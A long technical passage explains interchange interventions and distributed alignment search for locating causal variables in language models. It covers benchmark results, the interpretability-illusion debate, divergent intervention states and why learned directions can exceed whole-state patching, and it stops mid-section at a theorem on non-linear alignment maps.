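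$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{b\leftarrow s} = H_{b\leftarrow s}\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that this score uses only the small model's final answer and never examines its inner workings. Any two hypotheses that predict the same answers for the same swaps will get the same score.

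The network's top answer is sometimes too coarse a measure. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studies sentence structure by swapping subspaces between minimally different sentences. It measures how much probability the source's continuation gains relative to what the base's continuation loses, which can detect a swap that pushes the network in the predicted direction without changing its top answer.

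### Learning the subspace

In the two-neuron network we could work out the direction by hand. A layer of a language model may have 4,096 dimensions, and before 2023 researchers mostly tried out groups of neurons one after another. Distributed alignment search (DAS) replaces this search with gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. Choose a network that performs the task well, and freeze its weights.
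2. Write a causal model of the task. Choose one of its variables, a place in the network and a number of dimensions, $k$.
3. Draw pairs of inputs. For each pair, run the causal model on the base with the variable set to its source value, and record the answer as the label.
4. Start with a random rotation of the layer's axes. Run the network on both inputs, rotate both states, copy the first $k$ coordinates from source to base, rotate back and let the remaining layers compute.
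5. Compare the network's output with the label using cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the network gives the label a high probability. Adjust the rotation to reduce the loss, and repeat from step 4.
6. Measure IIA, preferably on pairs that played no part in the training.

In the price example, the base might have bounds of 2 and 8 and a price of 1, and the source the same bounds and a price of 5. If the variable is "the price is above the lower bound", the causal model's answer on the base changes from "no" to "yes", so "yes" is the label. The network never learns to give this answer, because only the rotation changes. (Whether training the rotation can still create an effect that the network does not normally use is a separate problem.)

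The number of dimensions matters. If $k$ is too small, the subspace may miss part of the variable, and if it is too large, the swap approaches whole-state patching. The plain method requires a separate run for each $k$. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It gives the $i$-th rotated coordinate a weight

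$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Coordinates between the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$ have weights near 1 and come mostly from the source, and those outside come mostly from the base. Because the weights change smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries. During training $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, so that each coordinate ends up either swapped or untouched.

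The choice of training labels also matters, because they normally come from a causal model that always answers correctly, while networks make mistakes. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces of Gemma-2-2B on science questions with four options, then swapped them between new questions. In 111 test pairs, the network had answered the source question wrongly. Swapping a subspace trained on the network's own probabilities carried that wrong answer over to the base question 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a subspace trained on correct answers. This is expected, because a correct answer that the network did not give describes the task rather than the network's state.

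### From equality judgments to Alpaca

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in 2023 with a task from psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. The natural causal model first computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results.

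In the first layer of a small trained network, DAS found subspaces for the two decisions with an IIA of 100%. The best groups of neurons from a systematic search reached 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 73%. Guessing would give about 50%. An experimenter who looked only at neurons would therefore have had little reason to think the network made the two decisions. A rival causal model, in which the network only stores the identity of the first object and does everything else at the end, never scored above 55%. These scores are for the pairs used in training, and each is the best of three runs.

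Wu and colleagues then applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, using the price task described above. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four causal models:

| Variable or variables in the causal model | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Price is above the lower bound | 90% |
| Price is above the lower bound; price is below the upper bound | 86% |
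| Midpoint of the two bounds | 70% |
| Identity of the whole interval | 72% |

The last two scores are less impressive than they look because random rotations already give about 60% for those causal models, compared with about 50% for the first two. A score can exceed the network's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a wrong answer.

The best evidence came from testing learned rotations on new prompts. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, and it scored 95% on prompts with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. Another rotation, learned on prompts with "yes" and "no" answers, scored 83% on prompts that asked for "True" and "False", where Alpaca itself was right 84% of the time. Success in both tests would be very unlikely if the subspace had stored particular prices or answer words. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5 to 10%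 of the dimensions.

### What the method finds in newer benchmarks

Muratore and Mathis compare methods on MIB, a benchmark in which researchers look for stated causal variables in language models. Some of the variables are easier to find than others. The figures below give the IIA at each method's best layer:

| What is swapped | Chosen answer (Gemma-2-2B) | Position of correct option (Gemma-2-2B) | Carry in addition (Llama-3.1-8B) |
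|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 100% | 77% | 45% |
| Random subspace | 28% | 33% | 26% |
| Selected SAE latents | 90% | 65% | 55% |
| Subspace learned by DAS | 97% | 93% | 65% |

The first two columns concern multiple-choice questions. Whole-state patching is perfect for the chosen answer, as it was in the two-neuron network, but does worse than DAS for the position of the correct option. The source and the base may label their options differently, so the network should give the label at the source's position in the *base's* list. Copying the whole state can also carry over the source's label.

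The carry is harder to isolate, and on Gemma-2-2B, DAS reached only 35%, the same as whole-state patching. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer failure in two versions of a language model that wrote out additions of four-digit numbers. Boundless DAS searched for a subspace representing the carry into the tens or hundreds column. On new problems, swapping the learned subspace produced the exact predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

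Wu and colleagues caution that a failed search does not prove that a variable is missing. The network may store it in a form that no linear subspace captures, or use a variable that nobody has thought to test. The addition results still show that the subspaces found there do not control the carry.

### When some swaps succeed and others fail

Most scores fall in between. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask how to interpret an alignment for which 70% of interchange interventions succeed. The hypothesis could be mostly right, or it could be completely misleading but happen to predict many of the answers.

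Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ between 1 and 10, and searched each layer for several possible variables. Up to layer 4 they could find $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ separately. At layer 11 they could find only the complete sum. Between those layers, the partial sum $X + Y$ and the other candidates were only partly accurate. The complete sum scored 100% at every layer, but they call this hypothesis trivial because it doesn't explain how the network gets from the inputs to the answer.

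Their solution lets different causal models cover different inputs. For each model, an algorithm looks for a large set of inputs among which swaps succeed at some required rate, such as 95%. It keeps the model with the largest set, removes those inputs and repeats the search. The trivial model covers any inputs left over. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs covered by the other models. On a task with 64 expressions of Boolean logic, single models covered at most half of the inputs when every swap had to succeed. Two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%.

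The algorithm starts from the best member of a combination, so the combination can't cover fewer inputs than that member. Only the size of the increase is informative, and here it is large. But the result is a list of inputs for each causal model, and without a rule that describes the lists, it is unclear why the network would process those inputs differently.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such a rule. They make each input a point in a graph and connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then look for a "bucket", a group of inputs with at least 98% of the possible connections between them, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

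In one of their examples, a wrong hypothesis got a fairly high score. They trained GPT-2 small to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, where each $o$ is true half the time. At an early position, DAS aligned a subspace with the final answer at an IIA of 0.78. The buckets showed that swaps worked between two inputs on which $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was false, and between two on which it was true, but often failed between inputs from different groups. The subspace seems to have carried only $o_3$.

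A calculation supports this reading. Suppose a swap replaces only $o_3$. If the source's $o_3$ is true, the network answers "true", which is also the source's answer, so the swap succeeds. If the source's $o_3$ is false, the network's answer depends on the base's value of $o_1 \wedge o_2$, while the predicted answer depends on the source's value. These values agree with probability $(1/4)^2 + (3/4)^2 = 0.625$ if the three variables are independent. The expected IIA is therefore $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625$, or about 0.81, which is close to the observed 0.78. The score of 0.78 thus reflects a subspace that held a different variable, $o_3$, rather than one that held 78% of the answer or held the answer 78% of the time.

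Li and colleagues added $o_1 \wedge o_2$ to the causal model and found a near-perfect alignment for it elsewhere. When they repeated the procedure, they also identified $o_1$ as a separate variable. These results showed that the network computes $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$ rather than the equivalent formula $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$.

Their second case uses prompts that list ten groups of items, such as who filled which cup with which drink, and then ask about one of them. The hypothesis was that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds the answer by the group's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected. Most questions in the bucket were about the first three groups or the last one, so the network seems to rely on position near the ends of the list but not in the middle. IIA was 98% on the inputs that a classifier based on SAE latents assigned to the bucket.

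A high score inside a bucket also doesn't support a hypothesis if the variable has the same value throughout the bucket. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the language spoken in a city, and IIA on new cities was just 14.3%. They found buckets containing only English-speaking or only Spanish-speaking cities in which IIA was about 98%. But swapping "English" for "English" should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect at all would pass that test.

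### The choice of interventions

IIA also depends on which swaps the experimenter makes. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compressed a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and compared the two networks under random swaps. They agreed 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. Each figure applies only to the swap probability used, so a published score means little unless the paper states how the swaps were chosen.

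Sampling error is easier to handle. If $n$ pairs are drawn independently, a standard bound used by Asiaee gives an error of at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability $1 - \delta$. About 740 pairs are therefore enough to estimate an IIA to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The bound holds only for an alignment chosen in advance. If researchers try many layers and report the best one on the same pairs, its score will tend to be too high.

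Asiaee states that no amount of sampling settles whether the small model captures the right causal structure. According to Wu and colleagues, a perfect score identifies a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. Muratore and Mathis add that several subspaces may support the same swaps, and that a subspace may change the answer by a route unrelated to the variable it supposedly holds. They use only linear alignment maps because success with a sufficiently flexible map would be much less informative.

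### Three ways of choosing a pronoun

All of these issues arise in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026). The prompts introduce a technician as "they", then a customer as "she", and leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. To fill it, a language model might retrieve the technician's pronoun ("they"), repeat the most recent one ("she") or rely on a stereotype about technicians ("he"). Trinley and colleagues call these mechanisms group binding, recency and stereotype.

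Trinley and colleagues used Boundless DAS to search six language models for a subspace for each mechanism. The best layers gave IIAs between 0.60 and 1.00. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, group binding and recency scored 1.00 and stereotype scored 0.90. But different mechanisms often predict the same pronoun, so one subspace could score well for several of them. They therefore built three datasets of 14,400 examples. In each dataset, two mechanisms agree on the source's pronoun and the third does not, which is meant to isolate the third. They then tested each learned rotation on all three datasets without further training.

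The tests distinguished recency but not group binding. On the dataset that isolates recency, the recency rotation had the highest score in all six models, and in Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.99 there and at most 0.12 on the other two datasets. On the dataset that isolates group binding, the rotation trained for it did not have the highest score in any of the models. Trinley and colleagues conclude that group binding and stereotype behave like one overlapping subspace, which makes sense because both link a pronoun to an occupation. This overlap means that their description of three separable subspaces is too strong.

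A test on attention heads fits the idea of a shared route. Trinley and colleagues identified heads that seemed to copy the occupation and its pronoun as a unit. Ablating 11 of these heads in OLMo-2-1B reduced the model's accuracy on 50 prompts from 94% to 16%, while ablating 11 random heads reduced it by 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, ablating the selected heads had no more effect than ablating random ones.

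Finally, Trinley and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that scores each pronoun by which mechanisms predict it. They fitted the weights to the probabilities that ten models assigned to "he", "she" and "they" after whole-state patching, and the fit reached a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1. This similarity between probability distributions does not measure the share of behavior explained, although they present it as explaining 91 to 99.5% of the models' behavior. Incomplete formulas also score high on this scale. With group binding as the only mechanism, the similarity was still above 0.86 in nine of the ten models, and in OLMo-2-13B it was slightly higher than with all three. Because the patches replaced whole states, the fit is also not evidence that it is the learned subspaces that combine to produce the pronoun.

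## Does a learned subspace's effect belong to the network?

DAS chooses a subspace because swapping it changes the network's answer in the predicted way. A high score therefore shows that the subspace can produce this change, but not that the network relies on the subspace when processing ordinary inputs. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how to tell whether it does, and recent measurements suggest that much of a learned direction's effect can come from how it was trained.

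### A direction built from two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. They call a direction causally disconnected if the state varies along it with the input but nothing in the later layers depends on it. They call a direction dormant if the output depends on it but the state has the same value along it on all normal inputs. Swapping either direction alone doesn't change the output, but swapping along the diagonal between them does. The source and the base differ along the diagonal because they differ in the disconnected direction, and moving the state along the diagonal also moves it in the dormant direction, which affects the output.

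Their example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden neurons and one output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals the input. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| What we swap | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
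| Neuron $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The diagonal swap gives the source's output for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%. But $h_3$ hasn't changed. The whole effect comes from $h_2$, which is zero on every input the network can receive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The feedforward block of layer 8 lies between these groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. It has 3,072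 hidden neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden state have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in this hidden state and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the log odds of the correct name over the wrong one (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities). A 100% reduction leaves no preference on average, and a larger reduction reverses the preference.

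| What we swap | Feedforward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the component that can affect later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feedforward block, the learned direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed its disconnected component, and swapping the entire hidden state made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. Every direction there can affect something later, so they counted as connected only the component that three of the name-copying heads read. The test sentences used new names and templates, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. When they replaced the feedforward block's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect can't depend on anything the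 block had learned.

In a further experiment, on factual recall, DAS found directions in the feedforward blocks of GPT-2 XL that changed a completion such as "Paris" to "Rome", and again the effect disappeared without the disconnected component. Makelov and colleagues proved that for each such swap, some small permanent change to the block's weights has the same effect on its output at that token. This would explain why other researchers had been able to edit facts at layers that did not seem to store them.

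Makelov and colleagues discuss another reading of these results, that the block might contain two meaningful directions whose effects cancel. In the three-neuron network, swapping along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4 and swapping along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, so a swap of the whole state would show neither effect. They consider this reading unlikely in language models, because their argument implies that such a pair would exist in almost every feedforward block between two communicating components.

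### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the test to $h_3$, the neuron that supposedly carries $x$ in the proper way. Its direction splits into two perpendicular components:

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).$$

The first component has no effect on the output, since $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. If we swap using only the second component, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. The good direction loses 80% of its effect, so it too would count as an illusion.

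This calculation depends on the vector's length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but the rescaled swap gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8), whose output is exactly 5. The test still can't distinguish the good direction from the illusory one, with or without rescaling. The network's output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), so the illusory direction has the same component after rescaling and also passes. Without rescaling, both directions fail, and the illusory one keeps more of its effect (40%) than the good one (20%).

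In so small a network, there may be no real difference between the direction (1, 1, 0) and $h_3$. Both papers note that rotating the axes of the hidden layer can give (1, 1, 0) the role of $h_3$. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula $x - x + x$, which copies its input in two equally good ways. Makelov and colleagues answer that in a language model such a rotation would have to mix a feedforward block with other components, which appear to do different kinds of work. This answer assumes, reasonably, that these components are the model's real parts.

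Wu and colleagues also argue that, in general, a good explanation will often include a disconnected component. Earlier layers determine the directions in which a state varies, and nothing makes these directions perpendicular to the ones that don't affect later layers. I think this is right, so a large disconnected component is a reason to suspect an illusion but doesn't prove one.

Their objections to the experiments vary in strength. They regard the result for the direction in the feedforward block as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They add that log odds can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds fall by about 50%, though the answer stays the same. But GPT-2 typically preferred the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log odds lowers that to roughly 6 to 1, which is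 a substantial change. Their criticism of the facts experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so they tested only the hypothesis that the network gives the source's answer.

The reply shows that the proposed test doesn't define what is wrong with a direction. But it doesn't undermine the result with random weights, which is enough to establish that DAS can find an effect where the network has learned no mechanism. Wu and colleagues would call a well-supported case "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That may be fair if we want to know what a network could do, but causal attribution concerns what produced its actual answers. The two groups disagreed little in practice. Both found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026)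 lists Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as a co-author of the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

A method can also choose subspaces without searching for large effects. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides a state into subspaces that carry as little information about each other as possible. This criterion would rule out the diagonal in the three-neuron network, because the value along the diagonal and the value of $h_3$ each fully determine $x$.

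### States that never occur naturally

The diagonal swap produced the state (3, 2, 1), which no input to the network could produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, argue that interventions commonly produce such states, and not only when they use DAS. Suppose the natural states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$, and two of them lie at $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ from its centre. Taking the first coordinate from the first state and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. If we try enough pairs, swapping coordinates will produce a state outside almost any shape. The exception is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, because every combination of coordinates in it occurs naturally.

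Grant and colleagues then compared natural states in language models with states altered by three methods: adding the difference between the means of two classes, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, and Boundless DAS. For each method, the altered states differed more from the natural states than two samples of natural states differed from each other.

Moving a state outside its natural range can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ does not change the result. Likewise, if later layers respond only to whether a value is positive, an unusual positive value does no harm. But whether a change is harmless depends on the claim the experiment is supposed to support. Adding $v$ can still alter the individual products that cancel in the sum, so it could mislead someone studying particular weights.

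Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs. They give an example in which states of four numbers feed three ReLU units, and the network answers "A" if any unit is active:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
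\end{aligned}$$

The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates $u_1$, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates $u_2$. The states for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and changes the answer to "A". But the only active unit is $u_3$, which no natural state activates. The result confirms the hypothesis, although the intervention used neither of the routes by which the network normally recognises class A.

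An unnatural state may also have effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", which depends on $u_3$ and on a signal from the context. When this signal is weak, the altered state gives "A" as intended, so an experimenter who tested only weak signals would not notice that it gives "C" when the signal is 0.9. No natural state would give "C" at that strength.

To fix this, they penalise unnatural states during training. If a swap should produce a state with value $u$ for one variable and $w$ for another, they average natural states that have those two values. They then add a term to the DAS loss that grows with the distance and the angle between the swapped state and this average. In the Boundless DAS experiment on the price task, a small weight on this term brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without reducing IIA.

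Grant and colleagues also tried a version that applies only to the subspaces of the causal variables. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced a measure of the distance between natural and altered states from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The learned subspaces also worked better on groups of classes outside the training data. These results are encouraging, but they come from a simple setting. Grant and colleagues warn that altered states closer to natural ones may still activate hidden pathways, and they have no general method for identifying which divergences are harmful.

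### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask how much of a learned direction's effect the network itself would produce. They compare patching each learned direction with patching the whole state at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it can't create an effect by selecting a convenient direction. In CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching, even though the whole state includes the learned direction. The direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted in the residual stream also scored higher than the whole state, at 140.7% versus 123.6%.

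Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source state and the base state. Let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each neuron's activation changes. Here the output is the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. To first order, meaning that we treat the output as a weighted sum of the activations, swapping along a direction $d$ of length one has the effect

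$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

The second factor is how far the swap moves the state, and the first is how strongly the output responds to that movement. If we divide the space into perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$, then

$$\sum_j e(d_j) = w \cdot \Delta,$$

which is the effect of swapping the whole state. The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole, and one part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output back.

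For example, let the state have two neurons, with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The input changes only the first neuron, but the output depends equally on both.

| What we swap | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction perpendicular to that | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

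The halfway direction has the largest effect possible, but it doesn't isolate anything better than (1, 0) does. Its extra effect comes from moving the second neuron, which the input never changes. The perpendicular direction moves that neuron back by the same amount, so its negative effect doesn't come from a separate mechanism that opposes the first.

If we turn the gradient to (0, 1), the output depends only on the second neuron, while the input changes only the first. Patching the whole state then has no effect, but a swap along the diagonal moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of 0.5. This is the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe, with the first neuron disconnected and the second dormant. At smaller angles, the same geometry exaggerates an existing effect rather than creating one from nothing.

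For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect of any direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w\cdot\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right),$$

and it equals the effect of the whole only if $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way. If they are at an angle $\theta$ of less than 90 degrees, the best direction has $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the effect of the whole. The same ratio holds for many pairs if their gradients share one direction and $\Delta$ stands for the average change. If the pairs have many different answers, no single direction suits them all, and the best one may have less effect than the whole state.

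### What the training objective selects

How close a method comes to this maximum depends on its objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz call an objective effect-seeking if a larger effect always improves the score. Cross-entropy, the usual loss in DAS, is roughly effect-seeking because it keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable. A target-aimed objective scores best at a particular size of effect. An example is the squared difference between the effect of the swap and what they call the total effect, $T$, which is the effect of replacing the entire input.

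*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (Bao, 2026) presents a related method, Concept DAS (CDAS), as less likely to push states out of their natural range. CDAS trains the swap to match all the next-token probabilities of the source run, not just to raise the probability of one answer. Other methods, such as taking the difference between class means, choose a direction without testing its effect.

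Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these objectives on 90 tasks in fourteen language models, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included subject-verb agreement, review sentiment, facts about cities and the choice between names. They first examined the last state before the output, where patching the whole state always produces exactly the total effect. They trained single directions from the same random starting points and changed only the loss.

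With cross-entropy, each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$. Some direction had an effect clearly above $T$ in 1,124 combinations of task and model, and cross-entropy DAS exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of them. With the squared error aimed at $T$, the effect was typically within 3% of $T$. The CDAS medians were between 0.91 and 1.06 times $T$, though individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. Only the loss differed, so the comparison is good evidence that the loss produced most of the excess.

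The geometry also predicted how large the excess could be. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change of the state was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole effect. An angle measured before any training predicted the actual maximum with a typical error of 2.1 to 5.6%, depending on the model. (These figures leave out Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its final scores and fits the first-order theory less well.)

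A change of noun does not explain why DAS exceeds $T$. If the whole state carries a second feature that opposes the first, a good direction should have a larger effect than the whole state. The noun could be such a feature in CausalGym's agreement tasks, where the source may replace "minister" with "senators", which changes the noun as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differed only in number, and DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 combinations of model and task.

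IIA often doesn't show any of this, because it measures only whether the answer changed. In 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS's effect exceeded the total effect, both DAS and whole-state patching were right on every test pair.

### Inside the network

At earlier layers, whole-state patching at one position usually has less than the total effect, so Tanyel and Ayvaz had to measure its effect separately at each site, meaning the last token of one region of the sentence, such as its subject, at one layer. In the six smallest models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 times $T$.

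Tanyel and Ayvaz's running example is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the source sentence replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with "vile" and "hated". At "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state had 0.09 times the total effect, but swapping the learned direction had 0.86 times. When they held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the learned direction's effect also dropped to 0.09. The swap had worked mainly by making later positions attend more to the verb, which copying the verb's whole natural state did not do. Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. This is an example of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe, although the edit is never longer than the natural difference between the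 two states.

Using the total effect $T$ as the training target does not solve the problem here, because a single site may carry only a small share of that effect. Squared error with this target gave effects well above those of whole-state patching, much as cross-entropy did. When the target was instead the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, the learned effect was close to the target. CDAS has a similar weakness. At 4,630 sites, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect even under favourable conditions, yet CDAS produced a significant effect beyond that of whole-state patching at 3,720 of them, and cross-entropy did so at 4,300.

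A direction found without training can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. With the task of choosing between names excluded, the difference between class means had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that effect, as expected from the geometry.

### Checking a learned effect

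Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports such an effect:

1. Measure whole-state patching at the same site in its best context. This means patching the site alone, or measuring what it adds when one other region of the same layer is patched too, whichever gives more on the training pairs.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
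3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the site. If the learned effect is also significantly larger than the reference, call the site off-route.

In every case, they would also repeat the swap with attention held fixed. The comparison at a single site is their route test. Applied to the movie review, with effects as multiples of $T$, it gives:

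| Site | Learned direction | Whole state in its best context | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | Below the reference |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | No clear excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | Excess |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | Off-route |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1.00 | Excess |

Off-route effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$, so a map of learned effects can still be right about the main path. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt CausalGym's map of one grammatical task in Pythia-1b, their results supported the published path. They also retested a well-known sentiment direction with a published score of 109.8%, on a scale where patching the whole state scores 100%. They got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0 to 137.4%, so the direction's effect may not exceed that of patching the whole state.

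The check measures the size of a direction's effect but does not establish whether the direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 shows an excess, even though Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for it. The check also does not settle whether two directions in a feedforward block cancel, because whole-state patching measures only their net effect.

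Whole-state patching is also a suitable reference for only some hypotheses. In all of these tasks, the predicted answer after a swap is the source's own answer, which whole-state patching should produce. Whole-state patching is less suitable for testing hypotheses about the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, because copying the whole state can also copy the source's labels. DAS beat whole-state patching on that task, and may well have done so by isolating the position variable.

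Whole-state patching at one site can also miss effects. The best context includes at most one other region, so an effect that requires three regions together would not appear. Similarly, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) finds that in a family of cubic models with affine connections between sites, patching sites one at a time cannot detect 30% of the possible dimensions when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. Patching part of a sentence can also create an unnatural mixture. In Pythia-410m, copying the whole states at the adjective and the verb of a review had about 120% of the total effect at two layers.

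The measurements inside the network cover single directions in base models, mostly with a billion parameters or fewer. The first-order theory is only a rough guide inside the network. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction had a larger effect than the theory's maximum, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching does not depend on the theory, because both effects are measured by running the network.

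## Can any network be fitted to any causal account?

The swaps discussed so far replace a linear subspace, and even with that restriction, a learned direction can have a larger effect than the network's own states would produce. But the definition of causal abstraction allows an alignment map to be any reversible function, including a non-linear one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all such maps are allowed and five assumptions hold, any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the same task.

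### The theorem

A general alignment map $\varphi$ turns the numbers in a state into equally many new coordinates, and its inverse $\varphi^{-1}$ turns them back. To swap a variable, we apply $\varphi$ to both states, copy some coordinates from source to base and apply $\varphi^{-1}$ to the result:

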